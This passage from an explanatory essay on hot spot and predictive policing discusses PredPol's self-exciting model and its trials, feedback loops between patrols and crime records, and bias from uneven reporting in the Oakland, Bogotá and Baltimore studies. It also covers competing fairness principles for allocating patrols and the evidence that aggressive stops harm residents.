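No one can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the program estimates this in two steps. It first uses initial guesses for μ, θ and ω to calculate the probability that each crime belongs to the background and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. It then recalculates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the trials, it used the last 365 days of records.

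Between November 2011 and April 2013, the police tried the model in three divisions of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, in England. Each day, the model and a crime analyst separately placed 150-by-150-metre boxes on a map, 20 per shift in each area. The targets in Los Angeles were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and Kent added criminal damage, violence and robbery. The researchers compared accuracy using boxes that officers had not received, so that patrols would not affect the results. The model was 1.4 to 2.2 times as accurate as the analyst, capturing 9.8 per cent of crime against 6.8 in Maidstone, 6.8 against 4.0 in Sevenoaks, and 4.7 against 2.1 in the Southwest division of Los Angeles.

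In Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day whether officers got the model's map or an analyst's, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. On days with the model's map, more patrol time in the marked boxes was associated with less crime, by about one crime per 1,000 minutes. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 per cent. On days with an analyst's map, the relationship was about half as strong and not statistically significant.

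The 7.4 per cent is weaker evidence than the accuracy results. The draw randomised which map officers used each day, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they have less free time on days with many crimes, so crime would tend to be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols did nothing. This problem affects both the model's days and the analyst's, which makes the comparison between them more informative, but the difference between the two slopes relating crime to patrol time is well within their margins of error. In the Foothill division, where each method had 62 days, there were 346 target crimes on the model's days and 347 on the analyst's, but that was too few days to detect a difference of a few per cent. Two of the study's seven authors co-founded PredPol and three others served on its board, as the paper discloses.

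The model's boxes mostly stayed in the same places, although the researchers put no restriction on where they could go from one day to the next. In the Southwest division, 97 per cent of the boxes were in the same place the next day, 75 per cent after 15 days and 62 per cent after 30. The analyst, who tended to put boxes on the latest crimes, repeated only 27 per cent the next day and 3 per cent after 30 days, and was less accurate than the model. The model's list still changed more than the one from Pittsburgh's moving average, since more than a third of its boxes had moved within a month.

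The formula helps to explain why the same boxes recur. If θ is the same everywhere, a box's long-run average rate is μ / (1 − θ), so aftershocks multiply every base rate by the same factor. On average, they are therefore most frequent where the base rate is already high, and giving extra weight to recent crime mostly selects the same boxes.

The trials also did not show how much the aftershocks add to accuracy. Mohler, Short and colleagues scored simple maps of the last three and seven days, which captured 1.8 and 2.9 per cent of crime in the Southwest division, compared with the model's 4.7. But the model had a year of data, and they report no score for a plain map of the same 365 days, so most of its advantage could come from using more days of data. In Pittsburgh, where researchers did make that comparison, the two self-exciting models scored 0.87 and 1.10, below the 1.31 for the 12-month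 average. Chicago provides better evidence for the aftershocks. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) reports a test by Mohler in which the full model outperformed a version with only fixed hot spots and another with only near-repeats, the crimes that closely follow an earlier one nearby.

### Telling a boost from a high base

The size of the boost is hard to measure because a place with a high base also has many crimes in quick succession. Two burglaries a week apart might mean that the first led to the second, or just that the street attracts burglars. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, examined the problem with 2,892 burglaries from one year in Pittsburgh. When their model included only the population density of each block, they estimated that a burglary triggered 0.76 others. The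 estimate fell to 0.59 when they added home ownership, the makeup of the population and whether anyone lived on the block, and to 0.45 when they also allowed for burglaries triggered by earlier thefts. In simulations, leaving out one relevant feature of the surroundings made the estimate too high by 0.18 on average, and made the boost seem to last 70 per cent longer than it did. No model includes every relevant feature, so the published estimates of self-excitation are probably too high.

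Even taken at face value, the boost from a recent burglary is modest for any one cell. In Reinhart and Greenhouse's middle estimate, each burglary leads to 0.59 more, spread over several months and several blocks. The boost decays over about 47 days, so 14 per cent of those burglaries come in the first week, and about a sixth of that 14 per cent fall within a 500-foot cell centred on the original burglary. That adds 0.0135 burglaries to the cell that week. An average cell had 0.0077 burglaries a week that year, so its risk nearly triples, to about 0.021. But a cell with three burglaries a year has a weekly rate of 0.058 and still ranks far ahead.

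### When recent crime improves the forecast

Short-term signals can change the list only where cells have nearly equal bases, usually near the cut-off. There, even a small boost can decide which of two cells gets the last slot, and it is a better tiebreaker than the cell number. The signal should add to the long record, not replace it. Lee, O and Eck take this approach in *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, using an Excel spreadsheet. They first find places that are consistently hot spots, then take account of the counts just before the forecast month. They report high accuracy in Portland and Cincinnati.

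Recent counts are more informative when the crime is common. Pittsburgh had 6,394 larcenies in the year of the trial, more than four times its number of serious violent crimes, so a few weeks of data contain far more information about larceny than about violent crime. Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, found a pattern consistent with this in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. Their neural network forecast crime 12 hours ahead in cells of 0.2 square kilometres, more than eight times the area of Pittsburgh's cells. The best version, which also used data on residents and people's movements, forecast violent crime better with 14 days of history and property crime better with 2. The network beat logistic regression and two other machine learning methods, but the researchers did not compare it with a 12-month average, so it is unclear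 whether it would have beaten the method that performed best in Pittsburgh.

For rare crimes, the gain from a complex model can be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between periods. *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (2018) describes a winning entry in a forecasting contest held by the US National Institute of Justice. The full model had the better Prediction Efficiency Index 75 per cent of the time, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler step of tuning the kernel density map for accuracy and making it account for time had brought a larger improvement. The full model helped more for some types of crime and some forecast periods.

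The rise also has to last long enough for the police to act on it. *Longitudinal Study of Crime Hot Spots* (Gorr and Lee, 2012) examined 21 years of serious violent crime in Pittsburgh and found that most temporary hot spots lasted only one month. Patrols assigned from the previous month's map will therefore generally arrive after the rise has ended. To arrive in time, the police need a forecast of where crime is about to rise, and they need to reserve places on the list for cells whose expected counts are too low to qualify.

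## Telling stable crime from records shaped by patrols

A hot spot list can also become static because of the patrols. Officers on a street corner record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, those records raise the corner's predicted crime, and the higher prediction sends the officers back. The resulting list looks just like one that reflects stable crime, with the same cells appearing every week and records that seem to justify them. Captured crime can't distinguish the two cases, because the later records used to score the forecast come partly from the same patrols.

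Knowing who noticed each crime helps separate stable crime from records shaped by patrols. Victims and witnesses report some crimes, and officers who happen to be there discover others. Patrol locations directly affect only the records of discovered crimes.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a police force has one patrol and two districts, A and B, with equal crime. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the force draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the patrol to the matching district. If the patrol discovers a crime there, the force adds another ball of that colour.

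Say A starts with three balls and B with two. On Monday the patrol has a 60 per cent chance of going to A. It goes there and finds a crime, so A now has four of the six balls and a 67 per cent chance on Tuesday. On Tuesday the patrol returns to A but finds nothing, so the urn stays the same. On Wednesday it goes to B and finds a crime, which lowers A's chance to 57 per cent. B's crimes count only on days when an officer is there to see them.

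The split eventually settles at a random value. A's final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With three and two balls at the start, the final share averages 60 per cent and has an 18 per cent chance of ending above 80. With 300 and 200, it would almost certainly end between 55 and 65 per cent. The correct share is 50 per cent in both cases, but the force will not reach it by collecting more data. When crime is equal, the loop therefore tends to preserve an old imbalance rather than enlarge it.

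When crime is unequal, the loop enlarges the difference. The next table shows a simplified case where the force has 100 patrols a month and splits them in proportion to the crimes it discovered the month before. Patrols find a crime on 30 per cent of visits to A and 20 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so the correct split is 60 to 40.

| Month | Patrols in A and B | Crimes found in A and B | Patrols in A and B with the correction |
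|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 15, 10 | 50, 50 |
| 2 | 60, 40 | 18, 8 | 60, 40 |
| 3 | 69, 31 | 21, 6 | 60, 40 |
| 4 | 77, 23 | 23, 5 | 60, 40 |
| 5 | 84, 16 | 25, 3 | 60, 40 |
| 6 | 88, 12 | 27, 2 | 60, 40 |

The force reaches the correct split in the second month but keeps moving patrols to A, because the extra patrols there find extra crimes. By the twelfth month, A has 99 per cent of the patrols.

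How fast this happens depends on how long the force keeps old records. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent to the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second. But if each district starts with 100 balls and no ball ever leaves the urn, the expected split of patrols after ten years of daily visits is still about 47 to 53, which is almost correct. The second district would need trillions of recorded crimes to receive even 90 per cent of patrols. Real programs use only recent data, covering two to five years according to PredPol's specifications, so they can go wrong sooner than this urn, though more slowly than the force in the table.

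A ranked list can become fixed even faster. If the list has room for only one of two districts, the one with more records gets the patrol every time, and police never discover crime in the other. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which crime started out random and uniform and police patrolled only the ten top-ranked regions. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

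The correction in the last column of the table discards discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If A gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the analyst randomly drops 90 per cent of the crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B. In the second month of the example, this leaves 40 per cent of A's 18 crimes and 60 per cent of B's eight, or 7.2 against 4.8, which is again 60 to 40. The effect is the same as comparing crimes found per patrol. Because the analyst only has to filter the data, the correction works with commercial software whose code is secret. However, it can't help with a cell that no officer visits, because there are no discovered crimes to reweight.

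### What residents' reports change

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. In the same two districts, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 75 per cent of patrols in the long run if officers discover about 69 per cent of all recorded crimes. A's share falls to 65 per cent if officers discover 35 per cent of the crimes, and to 60.5 per cent, barely more than the correct 60, if they discover about 5.6 per cent.

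According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80 per cent of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6 per cent. Feedback from patrols to crime records should therefore be a minor problem for a list of burglaries or robberies, but it is a serious one for drug possession, where there is usually no victim to call the police.

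These figures assume that residents of both districts report the same share of crimes. Ensign and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that their correction might not work if it is false.

### The Oakland simulation of 2016

Much of the concern about feedback in predictive policing comes from a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which Lum summarises in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010, and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find additional crimes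 where they patrolled, the algorithm selected those places more and more often.

One objection was that people may commit drug crimes far from home. HRDAG replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession rather than dealing, which makes residence a reasonable guide to where the crimes happen. It adds that the feedback loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because extra patrols make representative data unrepresentative.

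Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model on the same Oakland data. They paired the neighbourhood with the most drug records, 609, with a randomly chosen one that had only seven. The second neighbourhood had 1 per cent of the pair's records but an estimated 39 per cent of its drug use. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to assign every patrol to the first neighbourhood when it was updated only with crimes that patrols discovered. With the correction, that neighbourhood's share of patrols approached 61 per cent, its share of the pair's estimated drug use.

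PredPol answered that its forecasts used neither drug offences nor arrests. This is a good reason not to treat Oakland as a test of the product, but it doesn't settle whether the crimes victims report are a sound basis for a list. Lum and Isaac had raised that question themselves in their article, which the AI Incident Database has reposted. They noted that a major source of bias may be the community rather than the police, because citizens report many of the crimes.

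### Bogotá: a distorted list without arrests

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested a list that used only victims' reports. They took their figures from a survey in Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The share of victims who told the police ranged from 13 per cent in the district of Usaquén to 33 per cent in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

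Differences in reporting rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cell in Usaquén has 100 crimes and a cell in Kennedy has 50, and 28 per cent of victims in Kennedy go to the police. The records will include about 13 of the crimes in Usaquén and 14 of those in Kennedy.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime across 19 districts, matching each district's population and survey rates, and then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day for 189 days, each model selected its 50 top-ranked cells, which measured one square kilometre each and together covered nearly 6 per cent of the city. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

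The model with complete data selected about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model with only reported crimes gave Kennedy 126 per cent of the hot spots it should have had and Usaquén only 20 per cent, although Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims report crimes, needed 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy to get on the list. A moving average gave similar results, so the choice of model did not cause these differences.

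This simulation had no patrols and so no feedback. The distortion would still last as long as reporting habits stayed the same, and it would keep a hot spot list fixed on the wrong places.

To correct for unreported crime, Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the correct one, but it often picked the wrong cells within the district. If victims report 13 per cent of crimes, a cell with ten crimes will have 1.3 records on average, but it could easily have none or three. Dividing by 0.13 turns those counts into estimates of 0 and 23. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) uses a similar Bogotá simulation and develops a way to fit the crime model itself when reports are missing.

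The distortion in other cities may differ in size from that in Bogotá. American victims reported 63 per cent of robberies and 61 per cent of aggravated assaults in 2018, far more than victims in Bogotá. Analysts also cannot assume that victims in poor neighbourhoods report less. In the American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, neighbourhood disadvantage was linked to the reporting of simple assaults but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

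### The Baltimore simulation

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, from February 2026, tests whether plain hot spot policing has the same feedback problem as predictive policing by comparing PredPol with two heat maps, one using the last month of crime and the other at least a year. The researchers ran all three methods on Baltimore's crime records for 300 days from 1 January 2019. They ran each of eight settings 20 times, combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and a 40 per cent chance or no chance that a resident would report a crime.

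Each simulated day, the method assigned officers to places, and each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. The method then received the detected and reported crimes as data for the following day. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected. They also measured how evenly police were distributed among neighbourhoods and between those with mostly Black and mostly White residents, in absolute terms and relative to crime.

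Feedback affected ordinary hot spot policing too. The distribution among neighbourhoods became less even in six of the eight settings with the one-month map and in three with the long-term map. With PredPol, it became less even in all eight, and in most of them faster than with the heat maps. PredPol was still the most accurate method on average in seven settings and the most even in six, because it started from a better position. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings. A city that tried these methods for only a few months could therefore choose one that would do worse over several years.

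The direction of the racial imbalance depended on which crimes the data included. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most simulations. PredPol's patrols shifted further towards Black neighbourhoods over the 300 days when it used aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. With all crimes, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that most often received a larger share of police than their share of crime were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton.

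The racial gap shrank in some settings, but only where police had begun by favouring one group and were moving towards the other, so the gap might have reopened with the groups reversed if the simulation had continued.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loop. Real officers notice far fewer than half of the crimes in a neighbourhood. In the Pittsburgh trial, according to Akpinar and colleagues, about 20,000 hot spot patrols led to four arrests. The simulated patrols also never deterred a crime, although deterrence weakens the loop by reducing records where police patrol. But the simulation used the same reporting rate everywhere and treated the city's records as the complete truth, so it left out the problem from Bogotá.

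Baltimore's result depended on the choice of crimes, so other cities can't simply adopt it. The researchers recommend that each city run its own simulation before it starts using a system. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) provides a general framework for this, with predictive policing as one of three case studies. It runs many simulations with different settings to find which ones affect long-term fairness most.

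### Why uneven coverage went with lower accuracy

In Baltimore, the methods and settings that covered neighbourhoods less evenly also tended to be less accurate. This finding and the trade-off between captured crime and spread can both be true because they concern different things. In the trade-off, moving a patrol to a cell with less predicted crime must lower the expected score.

The Baltimore measure rewards spreading officers out because each additional officer in a neighbourhood adds less than the last. One officer detects 50 per cent of the crimes there, two detect 75 per cent and four detect 94 per cent. Suppose one neighbourhood has 60 crimes, another has 40 and the police have four officers. If all four go to the first neighbourhood, they detect 56 crimes. If two go to each, they detect 75. Captured crime has no such diminishing returns, since it counts every crime in a selected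 cell and each cell can appear on the list only once. The link was clearer with 400 officers than with 40, as expected if crowding officers into the same neighbourhoods was the reason.

In Baltimore, the researchers compared different methods and settings, and a poor method can be both less accurate and less even. The trade-off arises when someone deliberately adjusts a single forecast. When Mohler and colleagues added a fairness penalty to one model using data from Indianapolis, the model became less accurate. The Baltimore result therefore doesn't mean that an analyst who already has a good forecast can spread patrols without losing accuracy. Racial fairness showed no consistent relationship with accuracy.

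### What PredPol predicted in 38 places

In December 2021, The Markup, an American news organisation, published the largest analysis of real predictions, using PredPol reports that its partner Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The reporters excluded agencies with too little data, as well as any predictions from outside the period when the agency used the software. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties, from February 2018 to January 2021. Each prediction was a 500-foot square for officers to patrol during a particular shift. The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, an area with about 600 to 3,000 residents.

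The software predicted crime in some areas many times a day. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, had 12,187 predictions in less than two years, an average of 19 a day. In Decatur, Georgia, two block groups had more than 11,000 each in almost three years, and a third of the city's low-income households lived there. About a tenth of all block groups had no predictions. A block group contains 28 blocks on average, so these totals don't show how often the software picked the same square.

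In 32 of the 38 places, the block groups with the most predictions had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28 places, the block groups with the fewest predictions had a higher proportion of White residents.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that the software had no demographic information and that areas received more predictions because their residents "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". He also called the data erroneous because Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced extra predictions, and because the server contained test reports that the company kept generating after at least 20 departments stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the departments' dates of use, but it kept the Jacksonville data because the police there had received those predictions.

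MacDonald may be right about who reported the crimes, but people can report more crime without suffering more of it. Some departments also used the software to predict crimes that depend on police discretion. In Piscataway, New Jersey, it made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences. MacDonald said the company told its clients not to include such crimes but left the decision to them.

The Markup's analysis can't show whether the same areas kept appearing because of stable crime, reporting habits or feedback. The outlet acknowledges that it could not test whether the predicted crimes happened. The journalist Singal makes this his main complaint in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*. The complaint is fair, since a neighbourhood with more victims may need more patrols. Almost no department would disclose how officers had responded to the predictions.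 Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed that officers responded to less than 2 per cent of them. If those records were complete, patrols prompted by predictions were too rare there to create much of a feedback loop.

PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica by the time the analysis came out. Of the 13 agencies that answered the reporters' questions, 11 had stopped using the software. In 2023, reporters found that fewer than one in 200 of its predictions for Plainfield had come true. The chance of a crime in one small square during one shift is always low, so this result is less damning than it sounds. Even at Pittsburgh's chronic hot spots, serious violent crime occurred in only about 0.4 per cent of eight-hour periods. SoundThinking, which was taking over Geolitica's clients, said in 2023 that Geolitica would close.

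### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The best experimental evidence on race comes from the Los Angeles trial. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days randomly assigned to the model's map with arrests on days assigned to the analyst. It found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. More arrests occurred in the places the model predicted, but Akpinar and colleagues note that the numbers were similar or lower when adjusted for the amount of crime there.

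The trial shows that the model was not noticeably worse than the analyst. It doesn't show that either was fair, because both used the same police records and could have had the same bias. It was also a poor test of feedback, because officers switched between the two maps from day to day, so any crimes they discovered with the model's map would also have been in the records the analyst used later. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

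The Markup obtained arrest data from 11 departments and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. That finding is consistent with the Los Angeles result, but it could also mean that officers ignored the predictions.

### Checks an analyst can run

An analyst can start by ranking the cells twice, once by crimes the public reported and once by crimes officers discovered on patrol. If both rankings name much the same cells, feedback from patrols is unlikely to be the reason the list is static. Suppose instead that cell A has 30 reported and 20 discovered crimes, and cell B has 32 reported and 4 discovered. A leads by 50 to 36 overall, but B leads on reported crimes. If A received 200 hours of patrol and B received 20, officers found crime twice as often per hour in B, and A's lead depends on its extra patrols.

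The simplest remedy is to leave crimes that officers discover themselves out of the forecast. This removes little data on robbery or burglary, because officers discover few of these crimes. For drug possession it would leave almost no data, so the analyst would have to divide the number of discoveries by patrol time, as in the urn correction, or keep the offence off the list.

A police force that varies its patrols at random can also measure how they affect the records. In Pittsburgh, chronic hot spots had fewer recorded serious violent crimes in weeks with extra patrol than in weeks without it. Discovering more crimes on patrol would have raised the count, so deterrence outweighed any extra recording, at least for these crimes.

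None of these checks detects unequal reporting by victims. Detecting it requires a source other than police records, usually a victimisation survey, but few surveys are detailed enough. The American survey covers around 95,000 households and gives no figures for single cities, let alone neighbourhoods. Even Bogotá's is imprecise at the level of districts. If its 10,000 respondents were evenly distributed, the sample would have included about 95 victims from Usaquén, and the district's true reporting rate, estimated at 13 per cent, could have been anywhere from 6 to 20 per cent. An analyst can use such a survey to see that a whole district may be missing from the list, but not to decide which cells to add.

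Without a survey, an analyst can compare crimes that nearly always reach the police with crimes that often don't. Colombian police learn of most homicides but only 7 per cent of extortion cases, according to *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025). A district with 10 per cent of a city's homicides but only 2 per cent of its recorded extortion deserves a closer look, although it may simply have less extortion. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a more systematic version, which compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. The paper cautions that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime.

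The people who assign patrols may not use the results. González and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, describe an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of reports from each of two invented neighbourhoods, could look up the share of crimes that residents reported, and earned money for choosing the neighbourhood with more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75 per cent imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50 per cent imply 200. The captains were right 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 per cent of the time when they had to adjust for reporting. More than a third chose not to look at the reporting rates, although they were free to view. An algorithm that made the adjustment didn't improve the captains' choices on average, because those who ignored reporting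 rates also overrode the algorithm.

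## Deciding how much spread is owed, and to whom

Police who follow an accurate ranking can give one street extra patrols all year and give none to a street with almost as much crime. Whether they owe the second street anything is a question of fairness that better data can't settle. People who want to spread patrols appeal to need, coverage or the burden that patrols impose, and these grounds support different amounts of spread. Those who want to concentrate patrols reply that spreading them thinly prevents less crime and takes protection away from the people who are most often victims.

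### Like needs and greater needs

Fitzpatrick and colleagues take their standard of fairness from health economics. In *Equity*, Culyer (2001) asks how a public health service should distribute limited care, and starts from two principles that go back to Aristotle. Horizontal equity means giving equal resources to equal needs. Vertical equity means giving more to greater needs, in proportion to the difference. Fitzpatrick and colleagues apply both principles to places instead of patients, and claim that spreading patrols serves both.

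The claim about horizontal equity is easy to accept. Two cells with nearly equal crime have similar needs, so neither should get all the patrols. A single patrol slot can't be divided between them, but the police fill it again every week, and if they alternate or draw lots, the two cells' shares even out over a year.

Vertical equity is harder. In the three-cell town, A, B and C have six, five and one crimes a week, so patrolling in proportion to crime would give them six, five and one of the twelve weeks. This plan captures 43 per cent of crime, about midway between always choosing A and rotating equally. Its effective number of cells is 2.5, compared with 1 for always choosing A and 3 for rotating equally. Spreading patrol more evenly therefore improves vertical equity until each place's share of patrol matches its share of need. Spreading it further reduces vertical equity, because C then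 gets more than its share.

Pittsburgh's programme seems to have come fairly close to selecting cells in proportion to their violent crime. It had as many slots for temporary hot spots as for chronic ones, but the temporary slots covered five times the area over the year, so the average cell that filled one was selected about a fifth as often as the average chronic cell. Temporary hot spots had less than a fifth as much violent crime as chronic ones. They presumably had less crime in the weeks when they were off the list, so they probably got somewhat more than their proportional share.

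All of this treats recorded crime as the measure of need, and Culyer would object. He distinguishes being ill from needing care, because a patient whom no treatment can help does not need treatment. He defines need as the resources that would exhaust a person's capacity to benefit. Measuring that capacity means comparing how the person would fare with and without care.

Suppose street A has ten crimes a year, mostly inside bars, and street B has five, mostly robberies on the pavement. The police have a hundred hours of patrol to divide between them. Spending all the hours in A would prevent one crime, and spending them all in B would prevent two. In each street, the number of crimes prevented rises in proportion to the hours spent there, up to a hundred, and further hours would prevent nothing more.

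| Rule for dividing the hours | Hours in A and B | Crimes left in A and B | Crimes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to crime | 67, 33 | 9.3, 4.3 | 1.3 |
| In proportion to preventable crime | 33, 67 | 9.7, 3.7 | 1.7 |
| In proportion to the hours each could use | 50, 50 | 9.5, 4.0 | 1.5 |
| To prevent the most crime | 0, 100 | 10, 3 | 2 |
| To leave the smallest gap | 100, 0 | 9, 5 | 1 |

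Every row is a defensible reading of fairness or efficiency, and no two agree. Culyer shows in *Equality of what in health policy?* that rival definitions of need generally conflict. His own definition leads to the equal split, yet he warns against "slavish devotion" to allocation in proportion to need. He argues that people care about health care because they care about health, so a fair policy should aim to make health itself more equal. For the two streets, this would mean sending every hour to A and preventing half the crime that those hours could prevent. Culyer allows for compromise when greater equality would lower the total.

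Very few police forces know how much of the crime on a particular street their patrols could prevent, so they have to use the amount of crime there as a proxy. This is reasonable if patrols reduce crime by a similar percentage everywhere. An analyst who knows that a hot spot's assaults happen indoors should still rank it lower, because patrols are less likely to prevent them.

Need also has a lower limit, because nobody is owed a visit too short or too rare to prevent anything. Culyer accepts that a fair system will leave some needs unmet when resources are short, and he excludes ineffective care from questions of equity. If every cell in Pittsburgh got the same patrol hours per crime as a chronic hot spot, the average cell would get about ten hours a year, and the city would have to find some 70,000 hours.

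### Places that never make the list

The coverage argument is that the police owe every resident some protection before a crime as well as an officer afterwards, however their street ranks. Most violence happens outside the chronic hot spots, but under a static list all of the extra patrol goes to those spots, so people in residential areas with occasional violence never get any.

Pittsburgh's figures support the claim about where violence happens. The chronic hot spots selected during the trial, about 36 cells in any week, had 141 of the city's 1,461 serious violent crimes that year, so more than nine in ten happened elsewhere. The worst places also don't necessarily have many residents. Weisburd (2016) notes in *Does Hot Spots Policing Inevitably Lead to Unfair and Abusive Police Practices* that many of Seattle's chronic hot spots are in the central business district. Patrols there protect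 workers, shoppers and people on a night out, who may live anywhere.

One argument against spreading patrols more widely is that they would mostly find nothing to prevent. Pittsburgh's other 1,320 violent crimes were spread over more than 7,000 cells, or about one per cell every five years. In Vital City's *Hot-Spot Policing After Memphis*, Weisburd says that most streets in a city have no recorded crime in a given year, and that concentrating on hot spots lets the police reduce their presence where there is little crime. On most streets, residents lose very little by being left off the list.

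This reply refutes the case for visiting every neighbourhood in turn, but it has less force where there is some warning of higher risk. Temporary hot spots in Pittsburgh had four times as much violent crime as the average cell, so a patrol there had a better chance of being useful. Coverage is therefore a good reason to reserve some slots for places where the risk has recently risen or is about to rise.

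Extra patrol is also only one of the services that residents get. Weisburd points out that most American police departments already put more cars in areas with more crime so that they can answer emergency calls quickly. Culyer advises health planners to watch for people who are deprived in several ways at once, and the same advice suits a police force. A residential area that waits a long time for an officer and never gets preventive patrol has a stronger claim than one with a prompt response and private security guards.

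### The burden of being patrolled

The need and coverage arguments treat patrol as a benefit, but under the burden argument it is also something people have to put up with. Officers who spend more time on a street are more likely to stop, search and arrest people there, including people who have done nothing wrong, and these encounters can harm them. A static list concentrates the encounters on the same streets for years, while the whole city benefits from any resulting safety. Fairness then seems to require rotating patrols through more streets.

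The best evidence of harm comes from Operation Impact in New York. In the early 2000s, the police department began sending about two-thirds of its new academy graduates to high-crime areas called impact zones, and encouraged them to stop and question people and enforce laws against minor offences. In *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, Legewie and Fagan (2019) linked the zones' boundaries to the school records of more than 250,000 Black and Hispanic pupils aged 9 to 15, for the school years 2003/04 to 2011/12. The department redrew the zones about every six months, so the researchers could compare changes in pupils' test scores in current zones with changes in areas that were zones at some other time.

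Street stops rose by 33 per cent and misdemeanour arrests by 11 per cent when an area became a zone. After a school year in a zone, 15-year-old Black boys scored 0.15 standard deviations lower in English than they would have otherwise, about a fifth of the gap between Black and White pupils in the study. The effect on maths scores was smaller. Legewie and Fagan found no effect on Black boys aged 9 or 10, and no discernible effect on Black girls or Hispanic pupils. Black boys also missed about one more day of school a year.

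Two findings suggest that the policing itself, and not the crime that led the police to choose these areas, lowered the scores. Scores in future zones did not fall in the two years before the police arrived. Violent crime lowered the scores of most groups by similar amounts, whereas the zones affected only older Black boys, whom the police stopped most. Legewie and Fagan had no data on health, so they couldn't test whether stress or fear was the cause. Lower attendance may explain part of the effect.

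The same programme probably reduced crime, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. In *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*, MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) compared the zones with other blocks in the same precincts and found 12 per cent less reported crime and 53 per cent more arrests in the zones. Legewie and Fagan used more closely matched comparison areas and found a drop of only about 5 per cent in violent crime and none in property crime.

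MacDonald and colleagues also divided the stops by officers' stated reasons. Some were based on signs of an actual crime, such as a drug sale or someone studying a building to burgle, and others on general suspicion, such as a "furtive movement" or a bulge in the clothing. Stops based on general suspicion accounted for the largest part of the increase and had no measurable effect on crime. Only the stops based on signs of an actual crime were associated with lower crime. Officers chose whom to stop, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, but it suggests that New York could have kept most of the benefit while removing most of the burden.

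Evidence from elsewhere points the same way, although most of it can't separate cause from effect. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a 2023 review of 40 studies, found that people the police had stopped had more mental and physical health problems, thought worse of the police and reported committing more offences. The link with mental health was considerably stronger for young people. Only one of the 40 studies was a randomised trial. In a 2017 survey of New York adults, reported in *Associations between Experiences of Police Contact and Discrimination by the Police*, those the police had ever stopped were 68 per cent more likely to report poor mental health, after adjustment for education, income and whether they were born in the United States. People in poor health may also be more likely to be stopped, for example because they spend more time on the street.

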